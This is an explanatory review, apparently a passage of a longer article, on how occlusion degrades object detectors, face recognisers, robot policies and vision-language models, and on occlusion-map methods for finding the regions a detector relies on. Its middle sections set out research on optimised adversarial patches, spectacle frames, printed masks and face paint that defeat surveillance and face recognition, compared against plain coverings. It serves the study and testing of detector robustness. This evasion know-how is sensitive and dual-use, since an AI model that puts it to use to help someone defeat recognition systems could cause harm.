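| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% |

With a 227% rise in misses, a detector that had missed 10 of 100 objects on their original backgrounds would now miss about 33. The objects' own pixels stayed nearly the same, so the detectors had been using the surroundings as evidence. The drop in false alarms is less informative, because the new backgrounds were chosen to contain no detectable objects, which left fewer things to mistake for an object.

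Replacing the background with a plain colour raised misses by only 13% on average, while replacing it with blurry noise raised them by 32%. That test used a wider set of pictures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table. But they suggest that losing the usual background causes only some of the extra misses, and that an unsuitable or cluttered background causes more.

Pasting can leave visible edges, which might cause detection errors, so the developers also sorted 36,335 objects in unedited photographs by how well they suited the scene. They found the same general behaviour. Objects in unusual places could also be smaller or harder to see, so this check doesn't isolate the effect of the background as well as pasting does. Still, the two tests gave similar results despite having different weaknesses.

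To measure how well an object suits a scene, the benchmark uses normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(o, c) = log [ P(o, c) / (P(o) × P(c)) ] / (−log P(o, c))

P(o, c) is the share of images that show object o in scene c, and P(o) and P(c) are the shares that show the object and the scene respectively. The result is 1 if the two always appear together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never do. A boat and a harbour would score well above a boat and a car park.

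Detectors did best when this number was in the middle of its range and worse at both ends. This rules out the simplest account, in which detectors rely on familiar surroundings and a more typical background always helps. The developers suggest that a very typical scene leads a detector to expect details that the pasted object lacks, but this is a guess.

For most of the missed objects, the detector produced no usable candidate box, so lowering the score threshold would not recover them. A lower threshold helps only when the detector has found the object but scored it too low, as when a scarf reduces a face's score from 0.90 to 0.78 and the user lowers the threshold to 0.75.

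### Robots whose target is partly hidden

A robot must locate an object to pick it up, so a confident bounding box in the wrong place can be worse than a miss. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested three models that detect whatever object the user names: Grounding DINO, OWLv2 and SAM 3. When other objects hid most of the target, almost none of the models' confident detections were on the target.

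A falling score could at least warn the robot that something was wrong. Scores gave some warning for OWLv2 and SAM 3, where their correlations with visibility were 0.45 and 0.25, but the correlation for Grounding DINO was 0.00. That model's best box tended to surround the whole cluster of objects instead of the one the user had named, even when the target was in full view, so hiding the target made little difference to the score.

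Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, measured what hidden targets do to a robot's success at a whole task. They tested vision-language-action models, which take a camera picture and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. All the tests ran in simulation. The researchers placed an extra object between the camera and either the thing to be picked up, the place to put it, or both. They defined the severity of each occlusion as

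S = (A_full − A_visible) / A_full

where A_full is the target's area in the picture without the extra object and A_visible is the area that remains in view. They rejected scenes in which the target almost vanished. They also replayed the original demonstration in each scene, and kept only those in which the same movements still completed the task.

| Model | Success, target visible | Success, target partly hidden |
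|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88% | 57% |
| π-0 | 89% | 49% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 48% |
| OpenVLA | 93% | 41% |
| π-0.5 | 90% | 41% |

The model that did best on the ordinary tasks lost half its success rate. On a set of long tasks, which give a robot more chances to fail, every model's success rate fell from at least 79% to below 24%.

The replay shows that the extra object didn't physically block the robot. It doesn't show that the remaining view contained enough information to do the task, and an unfamiliar object might lower a model's success rate even if it hid nothing. Adding a second camera on the robot's wrist improved success by only 2 to 8 percentage points on the ordinary tasks, but by 22 to 46 points when the target was partly hidden, so much of the loss came from what the main camera couldn't see.

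Li and colleagues also trained a model to generate the wrist camera's view from the main picture before choosing its movements. It succeeded in 65% of the occluded tasks, compared with 57% for UniVLA and 74% when it received the real wrist view. The generated view can't contain anything the main camera failed to record, so the gain over UniVLA suggests that the older models weren't using all the useful evidence in the picture.

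### Has scale removed the problem?

General vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are trained on far larger and more varied datasets than most detectors. Those datasets presumably include many partly hidden objects, but tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the models still don't handle such objects reliably.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, added an object to the foreground of each of 1,365 photographs and asked 22 models about them. Some questions were simple, such as whether a bottle was partly hidden. Others were about what the whole object looked like or how much of it was hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models at 62.2%, compared with 89.6% for people and 35% for guessing. On the simple questions it scored 80.6%, compared with 96.9% for people.

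Larger models did not reliably do better. The 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 scored 51.2%, and the 78-billion version 51.0%. Reasoning at length before answering raised the scores of three models by about five points each. When the models had to choose the right description of a partly hidden object, their average accuracy was 57% when less than a fifth of the object was covered and 37% when at least two-fifths was covered.

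Models also counted less accurately in *CAPTURe* (2025) when something hid part of a group of objects. Their error rose by about six percentage points on real photographs. People were off by less than 4% on the same task, and the models' errors were about seven times as large. All of these models are now more than a year old, so their scores may not reflect how well current models perform.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested newer open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on pictures altered in 49 ways, including with plain masks. The heaviest mask over the centre lowered Molmo2-4B's accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 88.5%. The model could answer about 45% of the questions without the picture, so seeing the picture added about 44 points, and the mask removed about a fifth of that gain.

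Model size made little difference here either. The same mask lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by between 6 and 7 points, and that of the 30-billion version by 5.7. Other changes did far more damage than masks; enlarging the picture by interpolation, for example, took 33 points off Molmo2-4B's score. However, the mask always covered the centre of the picture, whatever was there, so it would often have left the most useful region visible.

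The most recent results concern a different mistake, failing to notice that a part is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) erased one essential part from objects in real photographs, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle, and asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. On the 452 edited pictures, the models correctly said no between 40% and 70% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 47% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 54% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 70%. Three people who answered the same question were right 98% of the time, though their answers had also been used to decide which pictures needed further editing. On the unedited originals, every model was right at least 94% of the time.

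These models seem to have inferred the part from the rest of the object. This could help when a part is covered, because a model that infers a handlebar from the rest of a bicycle may still recognise the bicycle when its handlebar is hidden. If so, current models may miss fewer partly covered objects than older detectors did, but be less trustworthy about what is in view. None of these four benchmarks tested the detector's task of deciding whether a partly covered object is present.

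Luo and colleagues found that adding an ordinary detector is not a good safeguard. At its usual threshold, OWLv2 detected the part in 74% of the edited pictures, where it was missing, and in 86% of the originals. Grounding DINO detected it in 89% and 90%, so its output was almost unaffected by whether the part was there. Even when the researchers gave the vision-language models a simulated detector report that correctly listed the part as not found, the models repeated between 44% and 85% of their wrong answers.

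## Plain coverings compared with optimised patterns

A printed patch held in front of the chest hides part of the body, as a blank sheet of card would. It also shows the detector a pattern that somebody has computed to lower its score. If the detector then misses the person, either could be the reason. Experimenters can separate the two with a control covering, a plain one of the same size in the same place:

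loss from hiding = result with no covering − result with plain covering

loss from the pattern = result with plain covering − result with patterned covering

In most studies that allow a comparison, optimised patterns impaired detection more than plain coverings did, at least in the model they were designed for. The size of the difference depends heavily on the model, the object and the kind of control.

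### What the optimisation aims for

Researchers design an adversarial patch by leaving the model unchanged and using a computer to adjust the patch's colours to lower the model's scores. A pattern tuned to a single photograph would stop working when the person moved, so they aim for a low average score over many people, sizes, angles and lighting conditions. They also usually restrict the pattern to colours that a printer can reproduce.

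Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, because a patch must lower the scores of all the candidate boxes on a person, of which there may be hundreds or thousands.

An optimised pattern exploits what one model has learned, so it may have little effect on a different one. Researchers say an attack transfers if it also works on models its designers didn't use.

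### Patterned spectacle frames

In 2016, a team at Carnegie Mellon University printed some of the earliest wearable patterns on spectacle frames to make a recogniser name the wrong person. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), the same team, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, digitally added frames with optimised colours to photographs, and frames with ordinary colours as a control. They used four recognisers, each trained to tell apart either 10 or 143 people.

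| Recogniser | Wrong, no frames added | Wrong, ordinary frames | Fooled by optimised frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| VGG, 143 people | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 14% | 22% | 100% |

Eyeglass frames hide very little of a face, and ordinary ones raised the error rate by only 3 to 14 percentage points. Nearly all of the effect of the optimised frames came from their pattern.

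Ordinary frames caused more errors before the team added pictures with frames to the training images. They made the larger VGG recogniser misidentify people 27% of the time, probably because some people's training photographs never showed them in glasses. The errors caused by covering part of the face are therefore also partly a result of training.

Three members of the team then wore printed versions of the optimised glasses, and the recognisers got 97% of the video frames wrong on average. The comparison with ordinary glasses was digital, so it doesn't account for printing or movement.

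Optimised frames transferred much better from the VGG recognisers to the OpenFace ones than the other way round. In the digital test, frames designed on VGG fooled OpenFace in 63% of attempts with the small versions and 88% with the large ones, while frames designed on OpenFace fooled VGG in only 10% and 12%. Ordinary frames fooled VGG in 3% and 5% of attempts, so the optimised pattern added only 7 percentage points in each case.

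Head angle affected VGG and OpenFace differently. Turning or tilting the head by 10 degrees roughly halved the odds of fooling VGG, while tilting it up or down by 10 degrees tripled the odds of fooling OpenFace.

### Patches held in front of the body

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 cm square to hide people from the detector YOLOv2. They added it digitally to photographs of pedestrians and measured what share of the detector's original detections remained. A patch of random noise left 87%, and the best optimised patch left 26%. Judging by the noise patch, covering part of the person accounted for about a sixth of the detections lost to the optimised patch.

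Optimising a pattern doesn't guarantee a large effect. Another patch by Thys and colleagues, designed to make the detector mistake the person for another kind of object, left 78% of the detections intact, not much better than noise. The best patch often failed when it was away from the centre of the body. They also filmed people holding a printed version, which seemed to work well, but they give no counts.

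A larger set of controls from Wu and colleagues shows that noise may not be a fair substitute for a plain covering. They tested patches on several detectors, including two versions of Faster R-CNN, here called C4 and FPN. The figures are average precision for detecting people, so lower numbers mean worse detection.

| Detector | No patch | Noise | Plain grey | Patch designed on this detector | Patch designed on YOLOv2 | Patch designed on C4 |
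|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 37.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 57.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, C4 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 24.5 | 21.1 | 24.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, FPN | 82.2 | 59.8 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 31.4 |

Plain grey coverings did more harm than noise to all four detectors. With grey as the control, hiding accounts for 25–29% of the loss on the two YOLO detectors and 55–61% on the two versions of Faster R-CNN. With noise as the control, those shares fall to 18–22% and 38–47%. The one-sixth share that Thys and colleagues found therefore probably underestimates the effect of a plain covering.

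For some objects, an optimised pattern worked no better than plain grey. A grey covering lowered the average precision for horses from 84.5 to 22.7, while a patch optimised to hide horses lowered it only to 27.9. For televisions, grey lowered it only from 75.4 to 61.8, but the patch designed to hide people lowered it to 12.4.

Thys and colleagues found that their YOLOv2 patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, but the YOLOv2 patch of Wu and colleagues worked even better on Faster R-CNN than the patches designed on that detector. Part of the difference is probably due to the photographs used in the design, since Wu and colleagues used 10,000 varied ones and Thys and colleagues used a narrower collection of pedestrian pictures. When Wu and colleagues designed a YOLOv2 patch on that narrower collection and printed it as a poster, it worked well on YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other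 detectors. Transfer from Faster R-CNN to YOLO was much weaker, and the patch designed on C4 lowered YOLOv3's score by only 8 points more than plain grey did.

Wu and colleagues also photographed people holding printed posters at 15 locations. One control was the best digital patch held upside down, which covers the same area with the same colours and texture. It worked poorly, so the detectors were responding to the arrangement of the pattern and not just to a busy print. All the patches lost some of their effect once printed.

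The sweatshirts better isolate the effect of the pattern, because a patterned sweatshirt hides no more of the body than an ordinary one. The best designs hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs but did not transfer well to other detectors. FCOS, a detector that the posters fooled easily, performed well against the sweatshirts. Only one person wore the sweatshirts.

*DAP* (2023), whose patches are meant to look like ordinary pictures, includes an informal control. Optimising a patch without the detector produced nearly the original picture, which had no noticeable effect on detection. The paper gives no figure for this, and the result may not hold for larger patches, because the grey patches show that a plain covering can do considerable harm.

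### Printed face masks

*Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) tested face masks with a set of controls. Thirty people walked along a corridor several times, wearing something different each time. The researchers measured the share of frames in which the recogniser matched the person correctly, counting only frames in which the system had found a face, so detection failures don't affect the figures.

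| Worn | Frames recognised |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.8% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask printed with a man's lower face | 30.9% |
| Mask printed with a woman's lower face | 28.4% |
| Optimised mask, fabric | 5.7% |
| Optimised mask, paper | 4.6% |

Hiding the lower face with a plain mask reduced performance by 22 points. Printing another person's mouth and chin on the mask, without any optimisation, reduced it by another 22 to 25 points, and optimising the pattern reduced it by a further 23 to 26. About two-thirds of the total loss therefore came from what was printed on the mask, including the roughly one-third that required optimisation.

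The difference was much larger under the system's rule for identifying someone, which required a match in seven of ten consecutive frames. The system failed to identify 29 of the 30 people in the optimised fabric mask, but no more than five in any of the control masks. The printed faces had greatly reduced the number of matching frames, but most people still had enough to be identified.

Zolfi and colleagues had prepared the recogniser for plain masks by adding masked versions of each person's face to the stored data. Without this step, the plain mask would probably have reduced recognition more, and the pattern would have seemed less important.

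The researchers also took the video of people in the optimised fabric mask and digitally drew a plain blue mask over the printed one. The recogniser then matched 57.3% of frames, about as many as with a real blue mask, compared with 5.7% when the pattern was visible. The lower face was covered in both cases, so the pattern must have caused the additional loss.

The mask also worked on recognisers that the team hadn't used to design it. However, all nine recognisers in the study were built on ResNet, so this is only weak evidence that the mask would work on other types of network.

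### Tests from 2026

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, designed patches using eight detectors (Faster R-CNN and seven versions of YOLO). They counted each detector's results without a patch as 100%. On one set of pedestrian photographs, a patch lowered the average precision of the detector it was designed on to between 0.9% and 28%. On the other detectors, the figure was always below 45%. The patches clearly transferred, but the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which detector in each pair was attacked, so the direction of transfer is uncertain.

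The paper doesn't include a plain covering as a control, but the team also tested an older optimised patch, which gives a rough upper limit on the loss that hiding alone could have caused. With that patch, the detectors scored 49% to 64%. If the older patch and the new pattern covered the same area, at least 33 percentage points of the loss on every detector came from the new pattern itself rather than from hiding.

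In the physical test, people wore a printed patch 24 cm square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to one side. The patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres, and was most consistent when the wearer faced the camera. Surveillance cameras are usually much farther away, so the result may not apply to street surveillance.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed patterns on a phone held near the mouth. They designed the patterns using three known recognisers, then tested them on a commercial face-recognition camera whose software they couldn't inspect. Five volunteers made 125 attempts with each kind of pattern. With the most effective kind, the camera failed to identify the person correctly in 56% of attempts.

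Patterns made with Zolfi and colleagues' method succeeded in only 28% of attempts on that camera. This suggests that much of their effect was lost in transfer, although a phone also covers less of the face than a mask. According to a caption in the paper, the camera still handles the person correctly when the phone shows a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern. This is the right control, but the paper gives no figures for it and no results by distance or angle.

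There is better evidence on face paint. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted stripes and chevrons on 20 people and photographed them in five head positions and at two distances. They compared two optimised patterns with a random one on ten recognisers. The table shows the average and some individual results for the more effective pattern, a chevron.

| Recogniser | No paint | Random pattern | Optimised chevron |
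|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The researchers designed this chevron using TransFace, but it did far more damage to the two FaceNet recognisers. The attacked model's robustness mattered more here than whether the researchers had used that model to design the pattern.

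The effect was also much smaller on real faces than in simulation. When an image generator added the same patterns to photographs, average accuracy was 88.0% with the random pattern and 26.2% with the chevron, a gap of 62 points, compared with 15 points on real faces. The real photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the team photographed each person on a single day, which made recognition easier. Several participants said their phones wouldn't unlock while they wore an optimised pattern, so a system with a stricter threshold might fail more often.

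### Strong patterns and dependable coverings

Computed patterns are a concern because they can greatly reduce accuracy while covering little. The spectacle frames left nearly the whole face in view, and a printed mask looks like something people might wear anyway. In tests with a good control, the pattern usually accounts for a large share of the drop in accuracy.

However, a pattern's effect can shrink when the model, the camera or the viewpoint changes, as it did with the sweatshirts, the frames designed on OpenFace and the face paint. In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to conceal identity, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) report that early patches lost much of their effect when a camera captured them under realistic conditions. They add that the field still lacks standard tests for changes in viewpoint and lighting. A person who relied on such a pattern often couldn't tell whether it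 worked on a particular camera.

A person using a plain covering doesn't need to know anything about the model, and the covered part is hidden from every model. The snoods and goggles that Petrelli and colleagues tested at a gate were often effective without any computed pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that covering the face would usually be a simpler and stronger way to stay anonymous than their paint.

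The usual objection to plain coverings is that people notice them, though some are more noticeable than others. A surgical mask attracts little attention, but good recognisers still work fairly well when someone wears one. Coverings that also hide the eyes and the bridge of the nose defeat recognisers more reliably, but they look odd indoors. Painted chevrons are also conspicuous. Wei and colleagues note that researchers mostly argue that their designs are inconspicuous instead of measuring it, so there is little basis for saying whether plain coverings or optimised patterns attract less attention.

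The plain grey patches used as controls are more informative about accidental misses than the optimised attack patterns. They suggest that a box or bag carried in front of the body could make a detector much less accurate.

### A plain rectangle in the worst place

In an intermediate case, the covering is plain but the attacker uses the model's output to choose its position, looking for the place where a rectangle of a given size lowers the score most. This requires some access to the model, but the covering hides no more than any other rectangle of that size.

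The proper control for a plain rectangle in the worst position, where it lowers the detector's score most, is the same rectangle in random positions. Suppose a face scores 0.90 and the detection threshold is 0.70. A grey rectangle lowers the score to 0.84 on average over random positions, and to 0.62 in the worst position. An optimised pattern in that same position lowers it to 0.20. Hiding an average part of the face therefore accounts for 0.06 of the fall, the choice of position for 0.22 and the pattern for 0.42. The pattern has the largest effect on the score, but the plain rectangle in the worst position already causes a miss.

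Wei and colleagues describe several attacks that also choose where to place the covering. One searches for position and pattern together, and another adjusts the size and placement of a patterned medical bandage. Because these coverings have computed patterns, their success doesn't show how effective a blank rectangle could be.

A search can also exaggerate the weakness, because the worst of many attempts may be partly bad luck. Borsukiewicz and colleagues digitally applied 100 random patterns to faces, and one FaceNet recogniser averaged 84% accuracy but scored only 27% with the worst pattern. A tester who finds a damaging position should therefore retest it on new photographs. If the score still falls, the rectangle probably covers a region the model relies on, and a hand or scarf in the same place could cause the same miss. Developers can use such rectangles in training for that reason,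 and some defences aim to guarantee a correct result wherever a patch of limited size is placed.

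## Finding the region a detector relies on

A tester can make an occlusion map by covering each region of a picture in turn and recording how far the detector's score falls. A search for the most damaging place to put a rectangle also tries many positions, but it keeps only the worst result, while the map keeps them all. The tester needs to be able to run the detector many times but doesn't need to know how it works. Interpreting the map is harder than making it, because covering a region changes the picture in other ways besides hiding part of it.

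### Sliding a square over the picture

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the method to find out whether an image classifier was using the object or its surroundings. They put a grey square over one part of a picture, ran the classifier and recorded the probability it gave to the right label. Then they moved the square and repeated this across the whole picture. The fall for a square at position p is

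fall(p) = f(x) − f(xₚ)

where f(x) is the score for the intact picture and f(xₚ) is the score with the square in place. Suppose a bare face scores 0.90, and the score is 0.55 with the square over the mouth, 0.78 with it over one eye and 0.89 with it over the forehead. The falls are 0.35, 0.12 and 0.01, so the mouth is the relied-on region. With a threshold of 0.70, it is also the only one of the three whose covering causes a miss.

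One of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the classifier's prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the network's strongest feature responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but covering a wheel lowered the score most. The part that activates a network most strongly is therefore not always the part its prediction depends on, which is a good reason to measure the score itself.

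The tester has to choose the size of the square. A small square may hide only half an eye and leave enough for the detector to recognise, while a large one may hide the eye and the nose together, so the tester can't tell which mattered. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the size of the covered pieces and what fills them affect the results of these tests.

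### What changes for a detector

A classifier gives one probability for each label. A detector gives many boxes, which move and change when part of the picture disappears, so the tester needs a rule for deciding how much of the original detection is left. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, supply one in a method called D-RISE. It compares the original detection t with each new box j:

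s(t, j) = overlap × class similarity × objectness

Overlap is the same shared-area fraction that testers use to match boxes to faces. Class similarity measures how closely the two sets of class probabilities agree, and objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the new box is to contain any object. Some detectors don't produce an objectness value, in which case D-RISE leaves it out. If a new box has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, their product s is about 0.50. A second box with values of 0.3, 1 and 0.95 gets about 0.29. D-RISE keeps the highest value, 0.50, as the measure of how well the detection survived.

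D-RISE also replaces the sliding square with random masks. It divides the picture into a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, and keeps or hides each cell with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, which softens the edges, and shifts it by a random amount. After running the detector on 5,000 masked copies, it adds up the masks, each multiplied by its survival value w:

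H = Σ wᵢ Mᵢ

M is 1 where a mask leaves the picture visible and 0 where the mask hides it. A region gets a high total if the detector still tended to make the detection when that region was visible. On 2020 hardware, computing these totals took about 70 seconds per picture with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN.

Since the tester can choose any box as the target, D-RISE also works on objects that the detector missed. For one missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps, so the detector had responded to them, but not strongly enough to detect the backpack. A map with nothing highlighted would probably mean that the detector had never learned the relevant features.

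Petsiuk and colleagues also averaged the maps for each kind of object. People's upper bodies mattered more than their legs. The region above a sink also mattered, although it lay outside the box. This region contained the tap, which the people who drew the training boxes hadn't counted as part of the sink.

Researchers tested D-RISE on a detector they had deliberately made faulty. They trained YOLOv3 on pictures in which a blue dot marked the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. The detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only a dot, and D-RISE's maps for those false alarms highlighted the dot. This is better evidence than a map that merely looks sensible, because the researchers already knew what the maps should highlight.

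### How much of an object is sensitive

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, reduce an occlusion map to one number. For each position of the covering, they take the highest probability of the right class among the boxes that still fit the object. A cell is "hot" if this probability falls below a chosen value. Their measure is the hot share of the object's cells:

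sensitivity = hot cells on the object / all cells on the object

In one example, a pedestrian takes up 30 cells, and five of these are hot, so the sensitivity is 5/30, or about 17%. The other four of the map's nine hot cells lie outside the pedestrian, which suggests that the detector also uses the surroundings.

A low share of hot cells means that most small coverings would do little harm if they were equally likely to land anywhere, but real coverings hide some parts more often than others. The five hot cells in the example are all on the head, which an umbrella or a road sign can easily hide. Suppose one face detector has five hot cells out of 30, all around the mouth, and another has ten, all on the forehead. The first looks twice as robust, but in a hospital, where many people wear masks and few cover their foreheads, it would probably miss far more faces. Cheng and colleagues advise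 looking at where the sensitive cells are. If a dog's head is often sensitive, for instance, testers should check whether the detector still finds a dog whose head is behind a sign post.

A cell counts as hot if covering it lowers the detector's score below a chosen value. When that value is the detector's own threshold, the hot cells are those that cause a miss when covered. A higher value also includes cells that only bring the score close to the threshold.

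### When the covering acts as evidence

The network also processes the covering, so the covering itself can lower the score, but all these methods attribute the fall to losing what was underneath. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier. When they blacked out a random half of each picture, many of the predictions were labels unrelated to the photograph, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", that fit the pattern of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were covered first. An occlusion map can therefore make an unimportant region look important.

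Covering an important region can also make it look unimportant, because the cover itself can add evidence for the object it hides. In one picture from *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, a mask over a garden spider caused background patches to be classified as "garden spider", so the drop in score would understate the covered region's importance. Changing the mask's colour made no difference, so its outline may have been responsible.

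*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* also gives figures for whole classes. ResNet-50 labeled some part of the background "garden spider" in 33% of that class's pictures when the spider was visible, and in 67% when a mask covered it. For the jacamar, a tropical bird, the figure rose from 33% to 72%. These pictures still contained real webs and leaves, so the mask may not be the only cause.

Other evidence suggests that the shape of the covering affects accuracy. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that removing random small squares lowered accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first. Scattered squares presumably create many more artificial edges than one connected hole.

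The colour used to hide parts of a picture also affects which regions appear important. Jain and colleagues tested eight fill colours with LIME, which hides pieces of a picture in many combinations and estimates how much each piece contributes. For ResNet-50, the regions picked out with different colours agreed hardly more than random choices would, which a test using only black would not have revealed.

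Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, show that a plain fill can change a network's features for an object it doesn't cover. They left an object intact, painted everything around it grey, and used the network's features from the object's area alone to search for other objects of the same kind. Ten networks kept 28% to 67% of the accuracy they had with the full picture. When a search failed, the features had typically become closer to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of the object's own kind. The loss was greatest for small objects, which kept 20% of the accuracy on average, compared with 80% for large ones.

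Part of that drop comes from losing the real background, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the grey paint alone. The ranking of the ten networks hardly changed when the researchers used black, blurred or scrambled fillings. One filling may therefore be enough to rank models, though it wasn't enough for Jain and colleagues to locate the important region in a picture.

Testers can fill the covered region with something that disturbs the picture less. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) covered parts of a face in skin colour to avoid unnatural edges. In its example, the "happiness" score fell much lower only when the mouth was hidden, and it sometimes rose when the eyes were hidden.

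With a vision transformer, the tester can leave patches out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that these networks mostly kept their original answer or gave a related one, even with large parts of the picture missing. Leaving patches out measures the effect of losing information more cleanly, but it doesn't better predict what a real scarf will do.

### Evidence that has moved

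Some heat maps are made from the numbers inside a network rather than by covering the picture, on the assumption that the numbers at one place describe that place. Aniraj and colleagues' tests on birds cast doubt on this assumption, and their tests on faces cast more. They measured how much better the right part of a face predicted an attribute than the wrong part did, using average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. With the network DINOv3, the advantage was 0.266 when they kept the parts separate from the start, but only 0.036 when the network had processed the whole face together. Numbers taken from the eyes after whole-face processing therefore contained a good deal of information about the mouth.

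Aniraj and colleagues found a similar problem in chest X-rays. They used a network made for such images, and in 53% of cases the part that most strongly indicated a medical finding overlapped the area radiologists had marked. Separating the parts raised this share to 62%.

A network can spread information from an object into background patches. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Swin and MaxViT, two networks that mix information widely, gave the object's label to at least one background patch in about 90% of pictures. When a mask hid the object, the figure fell to 36–38%, so much of the evidence in the background patches had come from the object. A map made from those patches could wrongly suggest that the network was relying on the background.

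An occlusion map avoids this mistake because it changes the pixels and records the final score. If covering the mouth lowers the score by 0.35, that drop is the right number for predicting a miss. But that drop may include evidence the network computed at the eyes, so it doesn't measure the mouth's contribution alone.

### Two parts that can replace each other

Suppose a face detector needs either the eyes or the mouth, and has a threshold of 0.70.

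| Covered | Score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | – |
| Eyes | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Mouth | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Eyes and mouth | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Suppose a detector can find a face as long as either the eyes or the mouth is visible. A map made by sliding a small covering square across the image would show almost no effect at either feature, because the other would still be visible. A tester might conclude that the detector didn't rely on the eyes or the mouth, yet it would miss someone wearing sunglasses and a scarf. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that covering one patch measures its effect only when everything else is visible, not when other patches are covered too.

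A fairer number for the eyes is the average of two falls, one with the mouth visible and one with it already hidden:

(0.90 − 0.88 + 0.87 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.32

The same calculation for the mouth gives 0.33, and the two values add up to the total fall of 0.65. This average is called the Shapley value, after a method in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players.

Random masking also identifies both parts. If each is hidden in half the masks, the average score is 0.885 when the eyes are visible and 0.89 when the mouth is visible, but 0.725 when a patch of wall is visible, since the wall doesn't affect the score. However, *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that such methods usually reduce their results to one score per region. The resulting map would highlight the eyes and the mouth without showing that either alone is enough for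 a detection, and a detector that needed both could produce a similar map.

Testing every combination of cells soon becomes impractical, since a 16-by-16 grid has 32,640 pairs alone. Grouping cells that belong together reduces the number of tests. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) does this for video by grouping regions that follow the same moving object and covering them together. For a face, five named parts give 31 possible coverings, few enough to test them all.

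### Covering compared with gradients

A gradient-based heat map shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Computing this for all pixels at once is much faster than running the detector on thousands of masked images, but it requires access to the model's internals. The effect of a tiny change is also a poor guide to the effect of a large one. When a detector is very confident, small changes anywhere may barely affect the score, even if hiding the mouth would cause a miss. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, combines gradients with the activity in one of the network's inner layers, so it can also highlight the wrong region if evidence has moved within the network.

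Petsiuk and colleagues compared the three kinds of map on YOLOv3's detections by checking how often each map's peak lay inside the object's box. They also removed pixels in order of importance, which should lower the score quickly if the map is accurate, and added them to an empty picture in the same order, which should raise it quickly.

| Map | Peak inside the box | Score while removing pixels (lower is better) | Score while adding pixels (higher is better) |
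|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 52% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 97% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE did best on all three tests, but its lead over plain gradients was very small when pixels were removed. Its large lead in the first column is less meaningful because that test assumes the detector uses the object. If a boat detector relies on water, a correct map would highlight the water and fail the test.

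Florez-Zela's *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) compared D-RISE with EigenCAM, which uses the detector's internal activity but not gradients. On 600 pedestrians that the detector YOLOv8s found, the average score while removing pixels was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM.

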